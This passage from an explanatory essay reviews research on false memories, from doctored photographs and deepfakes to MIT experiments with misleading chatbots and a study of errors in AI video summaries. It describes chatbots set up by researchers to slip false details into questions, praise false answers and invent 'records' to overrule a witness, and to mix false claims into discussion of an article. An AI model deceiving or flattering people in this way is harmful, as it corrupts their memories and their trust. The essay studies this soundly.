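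The rate also depends heavily on the procedure. *A picture is worth a thousand lies* (Wade, Garry and colleagues, 2002) reports that it ranged from 0% to 56% in similar studies up to 2002, with an average of 30%. In their own experiment, Wade and colleagues replaced the written story with a fake photograph. They borrowed childhood pictures of 20 students from relatives, cut out the child and at least one family member in Photoshop, and pasted them into a picture of a hot-air balloon. The relatives confirmed that none of the students had ever been in a balloon.

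In three interviews over one to two weeks, the students tried to remember the balloon ride and three real events. When students remembered nothing, the interviewer told them this was common at first. The interviewer then had them close their eyes and imagine the view from the basket, and asked them to spend a few minutes each night trying to remember.

None of the 20 participants remembered the balloon ride when they first saw the picture. Seven remembered it at least in part by the end of the first interview, and ten did by the end of the third. Wade and colleagues classed four of these ten memories as clear and six as partial. One student, who at first had "no memory whatsoever" of a balloon, later described a ride near school that cost about $10, probably on a Saturday, while the student's mother took the photograph from the ground. *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular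 Childhood Events*, by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, reports a repeat of the experiment in Scandinavia, where nearly half of the participants also claimed to remember the fake event.

The photograph probably wasn't the only cause of the false memories. No group went through the same interviews without it, and the memories grew slowly, which suggests that imagining the balloon ride was responsible for much of the effect. Students who "remembered" the ride were 45% confident on average that it had happened, compared with 91% for the real events they recalled. The MIT participants, by contrast, were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, perhaps because a bride's missing smile is much easier to accept than a forgotten balloon flight.

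Even a genuine photograph can help to implant a false memory. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004) asked 45 students to remember three events from their schooldays, one of which was an invented prank with Slime, the toy. All the students heard a description of each event, and 23 also received a real class photograph from the year in question. According to an article in The Psychologist, 23% of the students without the photograph formed a false memory of the prank, compared with 65% of those who had it. The photograph may have helped students to imagine the prank by reminding them what their teacher and classmates looked like, even though it was not evidence that the prank had happened.

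Although a picture can add a good deal to a story, Maryanne Garry and Wade later found that a short written account of the balloon ride produced more false memories than the fake photograph did. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on AI-made video, and note that most of the well-known doctored-photograph studies had no text group. The high rates of false memory in those studies may therefore have had little to do with the pictures. Text may be more effective because readers have to picture the scene for themselves, and what they imagine later feels like a memory.

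### Doctored photographs of public events

People who follow the news rarely have a first-hand memory to compare with a picture. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian participants either original or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 demonstration in Rome against the Iraq war. The researchers had added a crowd to the Tiananmen picture and police to the Rome one, according to Mind Hacks' *Ministry of Memory Distortions* (2007). UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) reports that the study had 299 participants.

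People who saw the doctored Tiananmen picture gave higher estimates of the number of protesters. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture remembered more violence, property damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join a protest in future. The effect appeared in younger and older adults.

Nash (2018), in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, then asked whether such a picture has to be convincing. In the second and third of three experiments, British participants saw a photograph of the 2011 royal wedding. One group saw the original, and another saw a skilful forgery with protesters and extra police. A third group saw a forgery with the same additions, deliberately botched. Some figures were the wrong size or colour, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. (In the first experiment, which used the 2012 Olympic torch relay,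 the third group saw a good forgery with a note admitting the alteration.)

In all three experiments, people who had seen either kind of forgery gave higher estimates of the share of protesters in the crowd. When Nash combined the results, both kinds had a medium-sized effect. The obvious fakes seemed slightly less effective than the convincing ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

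A photograph showing a motorcycle without a wheel influenced people's answers nearly as much as a professionally retouched one. This weakens the case for expecting false memories to multiply as AI pictures become more realistic. But Nash asked for estimates, such as the percentage of protesters, and people can raise an estimate without remembering any particular protester. Nash also found significant differences on only eight of the 28 questions across the three experiments, while Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus had found them in 16 of 27 tests.

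Pictures of public events also tend to come with text. Nash describes a 2013 study by Frenda and colleagues in which nearly half the participants said they remembered invented political events after seeing doctored photographs. One picture showed President George W. Bush on holiday with a famous baseball player. Only the caption included the damaging detail that this happened just after Hurricane Katrina.

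### Doctored video before generative AI

By 2010, psychologists at the University of Warwick had published several experiments on how manipulated videos affect false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues nevertheless write in their preprint that they believe theirs is the first study of this effect.

Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, had people watch and copy simple actions. The researchers then showed them doctored videos suggesting that they had performed other actions, and asked them to imagine performing some of these. Participants took a memory test two weeks later. Either the videos or imagination alone was often enough to distort what they believed and remembered, and the two together had a stronger effect.

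A companion experiment included the kind of comparison that the MIT study lacks. Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, filmed 60 people as they copied a research assistant's actions. After each person had left, the assistant recorded two more actions, such as saluting or clapping. Two days later the participants came back and watched one of three videos:

- In the doctored version, a split screen made it look as if the participant had been there watching the assistant perform the extra actions.
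- A second version showed only the assistant.
- A third showed a stranger performing the same actions in a different room.

All three versions made people more inclined to think they had performed the extra actions themselves. Even watching a stranger salute created some doubt, presumably because the action then felt familiar. But the doctored version had a much larger effect than the other two (Cohen's d was above 1.2 in every comparison), whose effects did not differ from each other.

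Here the forgery clearly mattered, whereas in Nash's wedding study its quality hardly did. The most likely reason is that people know a lot about what they did two days ago and need strong evidence to doubt it, but have only a vague idea of how many protesters lined a royal route. If so, realistic AI fakes should make more difference to people's memories of their own lives than to their impressions of the news. The MIT study did not test this, because no participant saw a fake of their own life.

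Another Warwick experiment, with 60 participants, concerned cheating in a gambling task. Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009) reports that the researchers asked people to sign a statement only if they had seen another participant cheat, which nobody had. Nearly 40% of those who watched a doctored video of the cheating signed, and another 10% did so when the researchers asked again. The statement was also signed by 10% of people who heard about the video but didn't see it, and by about 5% of a control group who heard only about the cheating. Some signers may have trusted the video without remembering anything, but the comparison shows that seeing the forgery had far more influence than hearing about it.

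Pataranutaporn and colleagues also cite earlier research on deepfakes and false memory in their introduction, so their claim to be first is wrong as worded. They may well have been the first to test videos that AI generated from edited photographs.

### Deepfakes compared with text

A deepfake is an AI-made video, image or recording that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. Gillian Murphy, a psychologist at University College Cork, has led two studies of whether deepfakes distort memory more than plain text does.

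In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2022) showed 682 people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Some participants later reported remembering the invented events, but the deepfakes did not consistently raise the rate. Their effect seems to have depended on the story. According to a reader's notes on 1Cademy, *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results*, a photograph or a deepfake produced more false memories than text alone for a story about the film *The Shining*, but not for one about Barack Obama, which more people recognised as fake.

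*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) tested false memories of film remakes that do not exist. Each of the 436 participants read short descriptions of four real remakes and two invented ones, and half of the descriptions came with a clip. For the invented films, the clips were deepfakes that fans had posted online. The table shows how many people falsely remembered each film.

| Invented remake | Description with deepfake clip | Description only |
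|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |

The average is about 49% in both columns. Each film had only about 100 people per column, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for one deepfake. Across all four films, however, it would probably have detected an advantage of ten percentage points.

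The 49% figure itself is less impressive because Murphy and colleagues counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen it, seen clips or trailers, or merely heard of it. Everyone had just read a description of the film, and some had just watched a clip, so a few of these answers were arguably true. When the researchers then warned participants that some of the films might be invented and asked how likely each was to be real, the invented films averaged 30 out of 100 and the real remakes 66. The deepfake clips did not make the invented films seem more real at this stage either.

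Ching and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed experiment on the effects of deepfakes up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers. Only two of them measured memory, and only six compared deepfakes with another form of misinformation. Two studies found deepfakes more credible than text, and two found no difference. The reviewers conclude that fears about a unique effect on memory may be overblown, but they call this finding tentative.

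There are other reasons for caution. Murphy led both memory studies and is one of the reviewers, so the evidence comes from a single research group. None of the 22 papers included a long-term follow-up, although people may forget that a video was dubious sooner than they forget what it showed. Many of the deepfakes were poor by the standards of the time, and standards have risen since.

The two memory studies are also limited in what they can show about the MIT result. Their deepfakes always came with text, so they tested whether a video adds anything to a written claim, and found that it usually doesn't. They did not test a picture on its own, which is what the MIT participants saw, and no one in Murphy's studies had seen a true version of the event first.

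### The missing comparison groups

A group that saw hand-made edits would probably have added little to the MIT study. If a retoucher and an AI tool both remove the smile from the same bride and produce nearly identical pictures, participants have no difference to react to. Even if the pictures did look different, Nash's botched forgeries suggest that even large differences in quality may not matter much for pictures of strangers.

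A group that read text would be more informative. After the first viewing and the game of Pac-Man, participants would read 24 short captions, half of which would contain a false detail, such as a bride who "looks on without smiling". Another group would read accurate captions, to match the control group's second look at the originals. In the MIT study, edited photographs added 1.5 errors out of 12. If false captions added about the same number, AI-edited photographs would be no more misleading than false captions.

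The result is hard to predict. The research on balloon rides and film remakes suggests that text would do about as well as edited pictures, but people may confuse two pictures of the same bride more easily than they confuse a picture with a caption. Murphy's experiments could not have detected any such advantage because they had no original picture.

Results so far don't show that AI-edited media mislead people more than the material used in older research. The MIT study's edited stills were about as misleading as that material, and there is only weak evidence that the edited videos misled people more than the stills did.

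### Cost, scale and default use

Pataranutaporn and colleagues base their case on scale rather than on AI pictures being more persuasive. They point out that in the older experiments researchers edited each image by hand, and someone had to win the participants' trust and guide them through interviews. This limited how many people could be misled. AI can automate the work and is now built into phones. Google's Best Take, for example, combines the best parts of several shots, and some cameras alter a picture as they take it.

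This is a better argument, though parts of it are old. Wade and colleagues wrote in 2002 that image-manipulation technology had recently become cheap, widely available and easy to use, and that camera shops were deleting former spouses from family reunion pictures. Wade said in a University of Warwick press release, carried by Medical Xpress in 2009, that "almost anyone" could create convincing fake images or video. Yet Ching and colleagues found that, as late as 2024, few researchers had managed to make high-quality deepfakes for their own experiments. Newer video generators have removed much of that difficulty, so Wade's claim is more accurate now than when it was made.

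The comparison with text also weakens the argument from cost. If a written lie distorts memory as much as a fake video does, liars have always had a cheaper tool. Cheap video would then matter mainly because it reaches people whom a written claim would not. After the film study, Murphy took a similar view. According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Murphy did not see deepfakes as a "uniquely powerful threat", but conceded that they could spread misinformation better if they went viral or stayed memorable for longer.

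Photo editing by default raises a concern that false text does not. Someone has to decide to write a false caption, and someone had to decide to paste a child into a photograph of a balloon ride. A phone can swap one facial expression for another without anyone making that decision, and its owner may never find out. Even if each altered picture is no more misleading than a sentence, people could therefore come across far more false details than anyone would bother to write.

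How much this matters depends on how often people see an altered version of something they have already seen and how large the alterations are. The MIT study measured neither, and some of its edits were probably much larger than the average phone edit.

An automatic photo tool can replace the person who made the balloon picture in the implantation studies, but not the interviewer who spent up to two weeks encouraging students to remember the ride. A chatbot might be able to do the interviewer's part.

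## The MIT group's experiments with misleading chatbots

Maes's group had tested a chatbot as an interviewer before it released the photograph study. In August 2024, Chan and colleagues reported an experiment in which a chatbot questioned people about a robbery they had just watched on video. The chatbot included false details in some of its questions and then confirmed them in its replies. The people it questioned formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview. In March 2025, the group published another chatbot experiment, based on a written article.

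### The robbery interview

Chan and colleagues found their participants through Prolific, a recruitment company for online studies. They kept recruiting until 200 people had passed the attention checks, which another 39 failed. Each participant watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a supermarket in 2019, without being able to pause it. They played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes, and then the researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 50:

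- The control group had no interview.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form. Five of the questions contained a false detail.
- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same questions in a chat window. The chatbot made no comment on their answers.
- The generative-chatbot group also answered the same questions, but this chatbot used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write a reply to each answer.

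The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of "the store where the robbers dropped off the car". There was no car, because the robbers had come on foot. The question is about the camera, so people can answer yes or no without thinking about the car. Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a human or an AI does it. The other four false details were a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

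In the survey, people went straight on to the next question after answering, but the generative chatbot replied first. It told a participant who had answered yes, "Your answer is correct," and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there. It added that the camera had probably caught "crucial footage of the robbers' vehicle" and praised the participant's attention to detail. By then the participant had read about the car three times, compared with once in the survey.

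After a second break and a questionnaire about how demanding the task had been, all four groups took a memory test, which included the question "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above 4, even a slight leaning towards yes, as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again. The table shows how often participants accepted the five false details, with the average number per person in brackets.

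| Group | Right after the interview | One week later | P value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% (0.54) | 20.4% (1.02) | 0.003 |
| Survey | 21.6% (1.08) | 29.2% (1.46) | 0.010 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% (1.34) | 28.4% (1.42) | 0.49 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% (1.82) | 36.8% (1.84) | 0.95 |

On the immediate test, all three interview groups had significantly more false memories than the control group. The generative-chatbot group had 1.3 more per person, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.7.

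The 36.4% figure is a share of answers, not of people. Chan and colleagues describe it correctly in their abstract, but elsewhere in the paper they write that 36.4% of users were misled. Flam reports that about a third of participants later remembered the robbers arriving by car. The published averages can't show this, because the false detail about the car may have misled many more people than the one about the tattoo, or many fewer. Anyone could calculate the figure for the car from the raw data, which are public.

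Yes was the wrong answer to all five questions about false details. The researchers did not balance these questions as they did in the photograph study, so people who tend to agree with everything would score as having many false memories. The generative chatbot may have encouraged people to agree, because it rewarded a yes to every misleading question. Error counts for the other 20 questions would help show whether it did, but the published tables don't include them.

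### How much the feedback contributed

The flattering replies were part of the design. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to tell participants that an answer matched the evidence if it was correct or accepted one of the five false details, and that it did not match if it contradicted these "facts". To make the exchange less repetitive, they also had GPT-4 add supporting detail about four-fifths of the time and stress a detail's importance about one-fifth of the time.

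Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they already believe, helps to explain the result. That fits the exchange about the camera, but the chatbot also contradicted people, and in one case it invented evidence to overrule a hesitant witness, which is quite different from flattery. It asked how a customer had reacted to "the robber with the tattoo", though no robber had one. When the participant replied that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot answered that this did not agree with "the records we have", and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. In the memory test, the participant reported having seen one.

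Comparing neighbouring groups gives a rough idea of where the false memories came from. Misleading questions on a form added 0.54 false memories per person to the control group's 0.54. Having a chatbot ask the same questions added 0.26, which could easily be chance (P = 0.59). The chatbot's written replies added another 0.48 (P = 0.04). So about 40% of the total increase came from misleading questions, a method Loftus used in the 1970s, and nearly as much came from the replies.

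The evidence for an effect of the replies is fairly fragile. The paper has the same mismatch between statistical corrections as the photograph study. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, the P value for the difference between the two chatbots would rise to about 0.20. Correcting only for the two preregistered comparisons would give about 0.07. The difference between the generative chatbot and the survey is more robust, with a P value just under 0.05 under the strictest correction.

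Even if the replies had an effect, it may not have mattered that an AI wrote them. The researchers did not include a group that received the same feedback from a person or on a printed form. Since each question had only two expected answers, somebody could have written most of the replies beforehand.

People can produce effects like this too. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment that Maria Zaragoza, who co-developed the modified memory test, ran with several others, in which witnesses formed more false memories when interviewers confirmed their made-up answers. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a recognition test. The robot misled them about as much as other people did.

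The experiment also had no condition with an accurate generative chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether a conversation about the robbery would have disturbed people's memories even if everything in it had been true. The experiment does not show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead a witness, because the researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details in them.

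### What remained after a week

Chan and colleagues write that the false memories the chatbot induced remained constant over a week, which is true of the average. But the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16, and the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

The generative-chatbot group still had significantly more false memories than the control group (P = 0.001). It no longer differed significantly from the survey group (P = 0.15) or the scripted-chatbot group (P = 0.10), and neither of those two groups differed significantly from the control group. The figure of "three times as many" therefore applies only to the first few minutes.

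The rise in the control group is surprising because nobody had misled these people about the robbery. Some of it is probably due to ordinary forgetting, which leaves people guessing, but the first memory test may also have misled them a little. In that test, all four groups answered questions about whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo, so the control group also encountered the false details, though later and in a more neutral form. A week later, some people may have remembered the car but not that they had read about it in a question.

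The first test also makes the generative chatbot's result harder to interpret. People who had already answered that the robbers came by car may have remembered giving that answer and repeated it, whether or not they still had any impression of a car. To check this, the researchers would need to test some participants only after a week.

Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others, since their number did not significantly increase. It is just as plausible that they are less stable. Ordinary errors became more common in the control group. If the same happened in every group, the number of false memories in the generative-chatbot group should also have risen, unless some of the implanted ones had faded.

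People in the generative-chatbot group might have made the control group's errors anyway, with the chatbot misleading them about some of the remaining details. At first, the control group was right about 89.2% of the details, so the chatbot would have had to mislead people about 29% of those to raise the error rate to 36.4%. After a week, the control group was right about 79.6%, and misleading people about 21% of those would produce the 36.8% error rate. On these assumptions, more than a quarter of the chatbot's influence had worn off.

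The researchers also tested each group's change over the week separately and did not test whether the changes differed between groups. A significant rise in one group but not in another does not establish that their changes differed. With 48 or 49 people in each group, the apparent stability of the chatbot groups could partly be due to chance.

The persistence is still important. One conversation of 10 to 20 minutes left people with about 0.8 more false memories out of 5 a week later, and the confidence interval, from about 0.4 to 1.3, is well above zero.

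### Confidence and individual differences

The researchers measured confidence by how far an answer was from the middle of the seven-point scale, so a false memory could score from 1 to 3. On the immediate test, average confidence was 0.48 in the control group, 0.84 in the survey group, 0.81 with the scripted chatbot and 1.02 with the generative one. All three interview groups scored significantly higher than the control group but did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no good evidence that the chatbot's praise made people surer of their false memories than the survey did.

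Even the difference from the control group is doubtful, because the averages count people without a false memory as zero. The generative-chatbot group's score was about twice the control group's, but this may be mostly because more of its members had a false memory to be confident about. The same applies a week later, when the generative-chatbot group averaged 1.12 and the control group 0.68. By then the generative-chatbot group also scored significantly higher than the scripted-chatbot group, which averaged 0.79 (P = 0.03).

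On the immediate test, average confidence in true memories ranged from 2.1 to 2.3 and did not differ significantly among the four groups. It fell slightly in every group over the week.

Chan and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that age, gender and education would influence how strongly the chatbots affected people. They conclude that their findings support it, although none of the three significantly predicted false memories. Three of the other traits were significant predictors. People with more general experience of AI or more interest in crime had more false memories, and people with more experience of chatbots had fewer.

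The result for interest in crime would no longer be significant after a correction for the 17 predictors in the model. The other two would still be significant, but they are hard to interpret together because people who know AI well usually know chatbots too. When two predictors overlap that much, a regression can give them opposite signs without either one meaning much on its own. Perhaps more surprisingly, people who found the AI more trustworthy were not significantly more likely to have false memories.

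### The misleading article chatbot

In *Slip Through the Chat*, the experiment published in March 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people a text to remember instead of a video. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the method in some detail. The researchers recruited 180 people with an average age of 35, half of them women. Each person read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, the researchers assigned them at random to five groups of 36:

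- a control group that did nothing further
- a group that read an honest AI summary of the article
- a group that read a misleading AI summary
- a group that discussed the article with an honest chatbot
- a group that discussed it with a misleading chatbot

The researchers used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, for the summaries and both chatbots. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten were about points that had appeared, and five were about the misinformation. As in the photograph study, participants could answer yes, no or "unsure", and they rated their confidence each time.

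This design is in some ways better than the robbery experiment's. Comparing the misleading chatbot with the honest one separates the effect of the misinformation from the effect of having a conversation. The test is also clearer, because participants only had to decide whether the article contained a point, which anyone can check against the text.

According to an unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, the misleading chatbot in the shoplifting condition mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. As with the robbers' car, the false claim is in the background and the question is about something else, so people forming an opinion on privacy may not ask themselves whether the article mentioned surveillance.

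The misleading-chatbot group had the most false memories of the five groups and the fewest correct ones. According to the blog post, it had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. This figure warrants some caution because the post gets at least one detail of the method wrong, stating that participants read all three articles. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the error rates. For example, it could mean that the control group accepted 5% of the false points and the misleading-chatbot group about 15%, or that they accepted 20% and about 58%, respectively.

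Accounts of the misleading summary's effect differ. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, and that the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. Hedrih reports that the group that read the misleading summary did slightly worse than the control and honest groups, but not by enough to rule out chance. Both accounts can be true if the average rose but the increase was not statistically significant. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment would have missed an effect as large as that of the robbery survey at least a fifth of the time.

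MIT Media Lab says the result shows that misleading chatbots produce more false memories than traditional text-based misinformation. The comparison text was one AI-written summary per article, so the claim is rather broad. A chat also differs from a summary in that it takes effort, it may repeat the same false point, and its wording depends on what the participant types. Any of these could explain the result.

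Hedrih reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups, and had the lowest confidence in their memories overall. Pataranutaporn told Flam that misleading summaries had a similar effect, and that people who read them also retained less of the real information. Hedrih, however, reports that the drop in correct memories after a misleading summary was too small to be reliable.

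### The three MIT experiments compared

All three experiments use an original, a distraction, misleading material and a test, in that order. The table compares the control group with the group that had the most false memories.

| | Photographs | Robbery | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 photographs | Silent video | One written article |
| Most misleading condition | Videos of AI-edited photographs | Chatbot with false questions and feedback | Chatbot that mixed false points with true ones |
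| People per group | About 50 | 50 | 36 |
| Time of test | Immediately | After a few minutes and after a week | Immediately |
| Possible answers | Agree, disagree, unsure | Seven-point scale from no to yes | Yes, no, unsure |
| Questions about false details | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| False memories compared with control | 2.05 times | 3.4 times at first, 1.8 times after a week | 2.9 times, according to the blog post |

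Measured against the spread within the groups, the robbery chatbot and the edited videos had effects of the same size, with a Cohen's d of about 1.19 in both cases. The chatbot's ratio is much higher mainly because its control group made so few errors. A week later, the chatbot's effect had fallen to 0.7.

The control groups also differed, since only the one in the photograph experiment saw the originals twice. If it had not, Pataranutaporn and colleagues would probably have found a smaller effect for the edited photographs and videos.

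The MIT Media Lab concludes that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort human memory. These experiments don't show that the capacity is unprecedented, since none compares an AI with a person doing the same thing. The robbery chatbot raised errors by 26 percentage points, the same increase that ordinary misinformation caused among younger adults in the conventional test mentioned earlier. The chatbot's effect of 1.19 is well above the average of 0.735 in the review of 480 studies, but the chatbot combined misleading questions, repetition, false evidence and praise. The survey, which used only misleading questions, had an effect of 0.64.

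Misleading material increased errors in all three experiments, but its effect on confidence varied. After the robbery interviews and the edited pictures, people were about as sure of their true memories as the control groups were. After the misleading discussion of an article, they were less sure. This may be because the robbery chatbot kept telling people they were right, whereas the article chatbot introduced claims that clashed with what they had just read. If so, a misleading chatbot that doesn't flatter its users may leave them with some doubt.

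Only the robbery experiment provides evidence about how long the false memories last, and its results can't simply be applied to photographs. The participants who looked at edited pictures received no feedback and nobody invented evidence for them, so they were more like the survey group than the people who talked to the generative chatbot. The survey group had 11 percentage points more false memories than the control group at first and 9 points more after a week, when the difference was no longer significant. Most of the effect of edited photographs might also last a week. But people can look at an edited photograph again during that time, whereas the survey group didn't see the misleading questions again.

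## Experiments on AI summaries and on writing with AI

The researchers chose the false details in all three MIT experiments, so none of the experiments shows what mistakes an AI system makes by itself. To find out, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first had two commercial AI systems describe a short video of a road accident and counted the mistakes. They then tested how a wrong detail in such a summary affects people who have watched the video. Sim and Kohno work at Georgetown University and Eiger at the University of Washington. This is the Georgetown experiment that the Washington Post described alongside the MIT study.

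### Twenty summaries of one accident

The 25-second video comes from earlier memory research and uses graphics from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A red car drives up to an intersection, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls down and gets up again. The driver gets out and the two meet. The intersection has a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other, as in the slides that Loftus and colleagues used in 1978.

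According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize every version five times, for a total of 20 summaries. They prompted the models for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. They then checked every summary against a list of 19 central details, which ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) describes as who did what, when and where.

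| Mistake | Summaries with this mistake |
|---|---|
| Left something out | 20 of 20 |
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 19 of 20 |
| Got a less important detail wrong | 18 of 20 |
| Got a critical detail wrong | 13 of 20 |
| Added something that was not in the video | 12 of 20 |

Each summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes. The average summary left out 51.6% of the central details, or about 10 of the 19, so omissions probably made up most of the mistakes. The false statements included claims of extra pedestrians, extra vehicles and erratic driving. One summary said that the pedestrian had moved slightly without entering the road.

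These are striking failures on a simple task, but they come from what is essentially one scene, since the two versions differ only in the sign. The prompt may also have caused some of the mistakes. It demanded at least 12 words for every second of film, which encourages padding, and that could explain some of the additions. It can't easily explain how a 300-word account of a collision leaves out the collision. (Perhaps the ban on speculation made the systems reluctant to say that the car had touched anyone.)

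Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, and both companies have since released stronger ones. The researchers list the single prompt and the small number of summaries as limitations. The count shows what kinds of mistakes these systems can make, but it isn't a general error rate for AI video summaries.

### The road sign experiment

For the second part, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific. Medical Insider's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian account of the paper, reports that 360 people began the experiment, 331 completed both sessions and 328 passed the attention checks.

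In the first session, participants watched one version of the accident. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then took a memory test about the video. The test had 12 questions with two possible answers each. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

Among participants who read a summary that named the right sign, 83.6% answered the critical question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. These percentages are consistent with 138 correct answers out of 165 and 73 out of 163. The difference is 39 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 48. Telling people that AI had written the summary made no significant difference.

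The gap is close to the 34 points that Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 with the same two signs. On this evidence, a false detail in an AI summary misleads people about as much as one in a questionnaire did then.

To introduce the false detail, the researchers took one of the better ChatGPT summaries and changed what it said about the sign, using text from other AI outputs. Some accounts of the experiment get the source of the detail wrong. ScholarPeer attributes it to ChatGPT and Gemini. ScholarPeer also writes that everyone who read the wrong detail misremembered it, although 73 people got it right.

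### Does a two-choice test inflate the effect?

SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss. But with 163 people, a result that far from 50% could easily occur by chance (P is about 0.2).

More importantly, random guessing is a poor baseline for this test. Someone who had never seen the video would probably answer the sign question correctly after reading the accurate summary, and would get it wrong after reading the misleading one. The scores therefore reflect what people had just read as well as what they remembered, so Neuroscience News is misleading when it calls the result a halving of recall.

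McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument about guessing also applies here. Suppose that 28 of every 100 people remembered the sign from the video, 39 had no memory of it and relied on the summary, and 33 guessed. After an accurate summary, everyone except half of the guessers would be right, or about 84%. After a misleading summary, only those who remembered the sign and half of the guessers would be right, or about 45%. These scores match the published results, even though the summary changed no one's memory in this example.

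But the figures also fit a very different explanation. If 60 people had remembered the sign, 7 had relied on the summary and 33 had guessed, the accurate group would again score about 84%. The misled group would fall to 45% only if 32 of the 60 had abandoned the sign they remembered.

A third group, whose summary didn't mention the sign, could distinguish these possibilities. It would score about 64% in the first example and 80% in the second. Such summaries would be easy to find, since the AI systems left out half of the central details.

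The high scores on the other questions make the first explanation somewhat more plausible. Participants got 91.4% of those 11 questions right on average, and 96.6% remembered that the accident happened in daylight. Yet even people who had just read the correct sign got it right only 83.6% of the time. Many participants had probably barely noticed the sign.

The two-choice format probably inflates the effect somewhat. People who didn't remember the sign could not say so, and the only wrong answer available was the one in the misleading summary. The four-option experiment by Wiechert and colleagues suggests that a better test would shrink the effect without removing it. Adding an "unsure" option might make less difference than expected, because the MIT participants who saw edited photographs chose "unsure" no more often than the control group did.

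Guessing alone can't have produced the gap, because people who guess at random do equally well after either summary. As in the 1978 and MIT experiments, the choice of comparison group may matter more than the number of options, because the accurate summary also helped its readers. In the two examples above, the harm alone is 19 or 35 points.

### What the summary study adds to the photograph study

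The MIT participants saw the edited pictures within minutes of the originals. In this experiment, a day or two passed between the video and the summary, which is closer to how people use meeting notes or incident reports. The result makes it less likely that the misinformation effect in the AI experiments depends on people confusing two things they saw at nearly the same time.

However, the delay came only before the misleading material. Participants read the summary and took the test in the same session. In the 1978 timing experiment, misleading questions did the most harm when they came after a delay and just before the test. The Georgetown and Washington study therefore doesn't show whether the error would still affect people a week after they read it.

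The text also had a larger effect than the pictures. The gap between the MIT control and edited-image groups was only 15 points, not counting "unsure" answers. Several things could explain the difference. People are more likely to notice a yield sign named in a sentence than a changed detail in a photograph. The MIT participants expected filtered pictures and had seen the originals very recently. Their result also averages 12 different edits, while the summary result comes from a single detail that earlier researchers had already used to mislead people.

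It is less clear how much the study shows about mistakes that AI makes unprompted. In the analysis of the 20 summaries, 13 got a critical detail wrong, but the most common mistake was leaving something out, while the experiment tested replacing one detail with another. SmarterArticles is therefore partly right to argue that the analysis showed that errors of exactly the kind used in the experiment are routine.

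Omissions probably harm memory less. The summaries in the experiment did not mention the time of day, and nearly everyone still remembered it. In the 1978 experiment with the skis and the shovel, people remembered an object better when the description left it out than when it named the wrong one. People who watched a car hit a pedestrian would also probably not forget the collision because a summary did not mention it. The researchers could test this by giving participants the summaries exactly as the AI systems wrote them.

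### The person who is supposed to catch the error

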